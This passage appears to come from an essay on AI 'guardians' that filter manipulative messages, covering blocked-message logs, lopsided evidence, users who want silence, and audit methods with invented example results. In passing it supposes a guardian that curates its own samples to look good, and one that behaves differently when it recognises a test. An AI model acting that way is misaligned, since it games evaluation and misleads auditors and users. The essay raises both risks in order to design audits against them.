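Even a guardian built on these designs will sometimes block a message outright. It could keep a log that lists each blocked message with its sender, a one-line summary and the reason for blocking it, and lets the user open the original. Users could then find the arguments they missed, but few will read a long list, so the guardian could also show them a small random sample every week.

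If one blocked message in ten contains a sound argument, a weekly sample of five has a 41% chance of including at least one. Over four weeks the chance is 88%. The sample has to be random, because a guardian that picked the examples could make itself look good by showing only obvious frauds. A persuader could try to fill the sample by flooding the guardian with messages, so the guardian should draw from different senders. The user should also be able to exclude some categories, so that someone who asked for protection from messages urging suicide doesn't find one in the sample.

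### When the evidence is lopsided

A guardian that gives each side equal space can misrepresent lopsided evidence, like the journalists Weatherall and colleagues discuss. If 18 of 20 good trials found that a drug works, presenting one trial from each side makes the evidence look evenly split.

The COVID-19 experiment gives a partial answer. Accuracy rose even though one debater always defended a falsehood, but in 8.6% of debates with mainstream judges, the judge went from a right answer to a wrong one. A single adviser who was right corrected 75% of mistaken judges, while debates corrected between 33% and 62%, depending on how confident the judge had been. However, a single adviser who was wrong persuaded about half of the correct judges to abandon their answer.

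So a guardian shouldn't stage a debate about a fact it can check. It can look up the mortgages in the registry and report what it finds. If it can't settle the question but the evidence leans one way, it should describe the balance ("18 of 20 trials") and link to the sources. Debate is most useful when the guardian can't reliably tell which adviser is right. The guardian will sometimes misjudge how settled a question is, which is a reason to keep the sources visible.

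### Users who want silence

A user who has asked to hear nothing against their religion may reject all of these designs, since each would let some criticism through. They could switch to a guardian that blocks it all. The ranking experiment offers some support for this worry. Stray and colleagues found that people with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences, although they spent a little more time on X.

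However, some people who ask for silence are objecting to tone. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a browser extension that rewrites the parts of a post a user finds harmful while preserving the post's meaning. In two studies, users valued being able to stay in communities they would otherwise have avoided. A believer who is tired of abuse might likewise accept politely worded criticism, perhaps as a monthly digest.

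The objection holds for a user who understands this offer and still wants to hear no arguments, because none of the designs can deliver an argument to someone who has turned them all off. The guardian could still suggest an end date for the block and keep the log in case the user changes their mind.

### How to audit a finished guardian

An auditor can begin with the method that Liu and colleagues used on debates, and put the same trick on both sides. For each question, the auditor writes four messages: one for the user's view and one against it, each in a plain version and a version with tricks. As in the swap test, the arguments on the two sides should be equally well supported, and people who hold each view should help to write them. The auditor then sends the messages from ordinary-looking accounts, since a guardian that recognised a test might behave differently. In this invented example,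 the table shows how many of each kind the guardian blocked:

| | Plain | With tricks |
|---|---|---|
| For the user's view | 4% | 61% |
| Against the user's view | 19% | 78% |

Adding tricks raises the blocking rate by 57 points in the first row and 59 in the second, so this guardian mainly reacts to technique. But it also blocks messages that challenge the user 15 to 17 points more often, with or without tricks. The 19% figure matters most to someone worried about blocked arguments, and it would not show in an overall average.

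The auditor needs many messages to measure a low blocking rate. If a guardian blocks none of 30 sound arguments, its true rate of blocking them could still be nearly 10%. If it blocks none of 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

The auditor should also count an argument as blocked if the guardian ranked it so low that the user never saw it, if readers of the paraphrase can't state the original reason, or if the argument is sound but users dismiss it because of an undeserved warning. The auditor should then repeat the tests with persuaders who have had time to practise on the guardian.

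These tests show what the guardian does to messages. To find out what it does to people's judgement, the auditor can recruit equal numbers who start with a true and a false belief about a settled question, much as Carro and colleagues did. Some use a guardian and some don't, while all receive the same mixture of honest and manipulative messages. Another group gets full information and plenty of time, to approximate semi-ideal conditions. The results might look like this:

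| Group | Right at the end, among those who began right | Right at the end, among those who began wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 70% | 35% |
| Guardian that blocks every challenge | 98% | 3% |
| Guardian that removes tricks and delivers arguments | 90% | 55% |
| Full information and time | 95% | 80% |

The guardian that blocks every challenge would look best if the auditor tested only people who began with the right answer. Also testing people who began with the wrong answer shows that this guardian preserves whatever its users already believe.

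When a question has no agreed answer, as with a religious doctrine, the auditor can still check whether a guardian brings its users closer to the informed group's views than they would be without it. Because individual errors can cancel out in a group average, the auditor could also give some of the guardian's users the full information afterwards, then measure how far each person's views shift and whether they reverse changes of view that the guardian let through.
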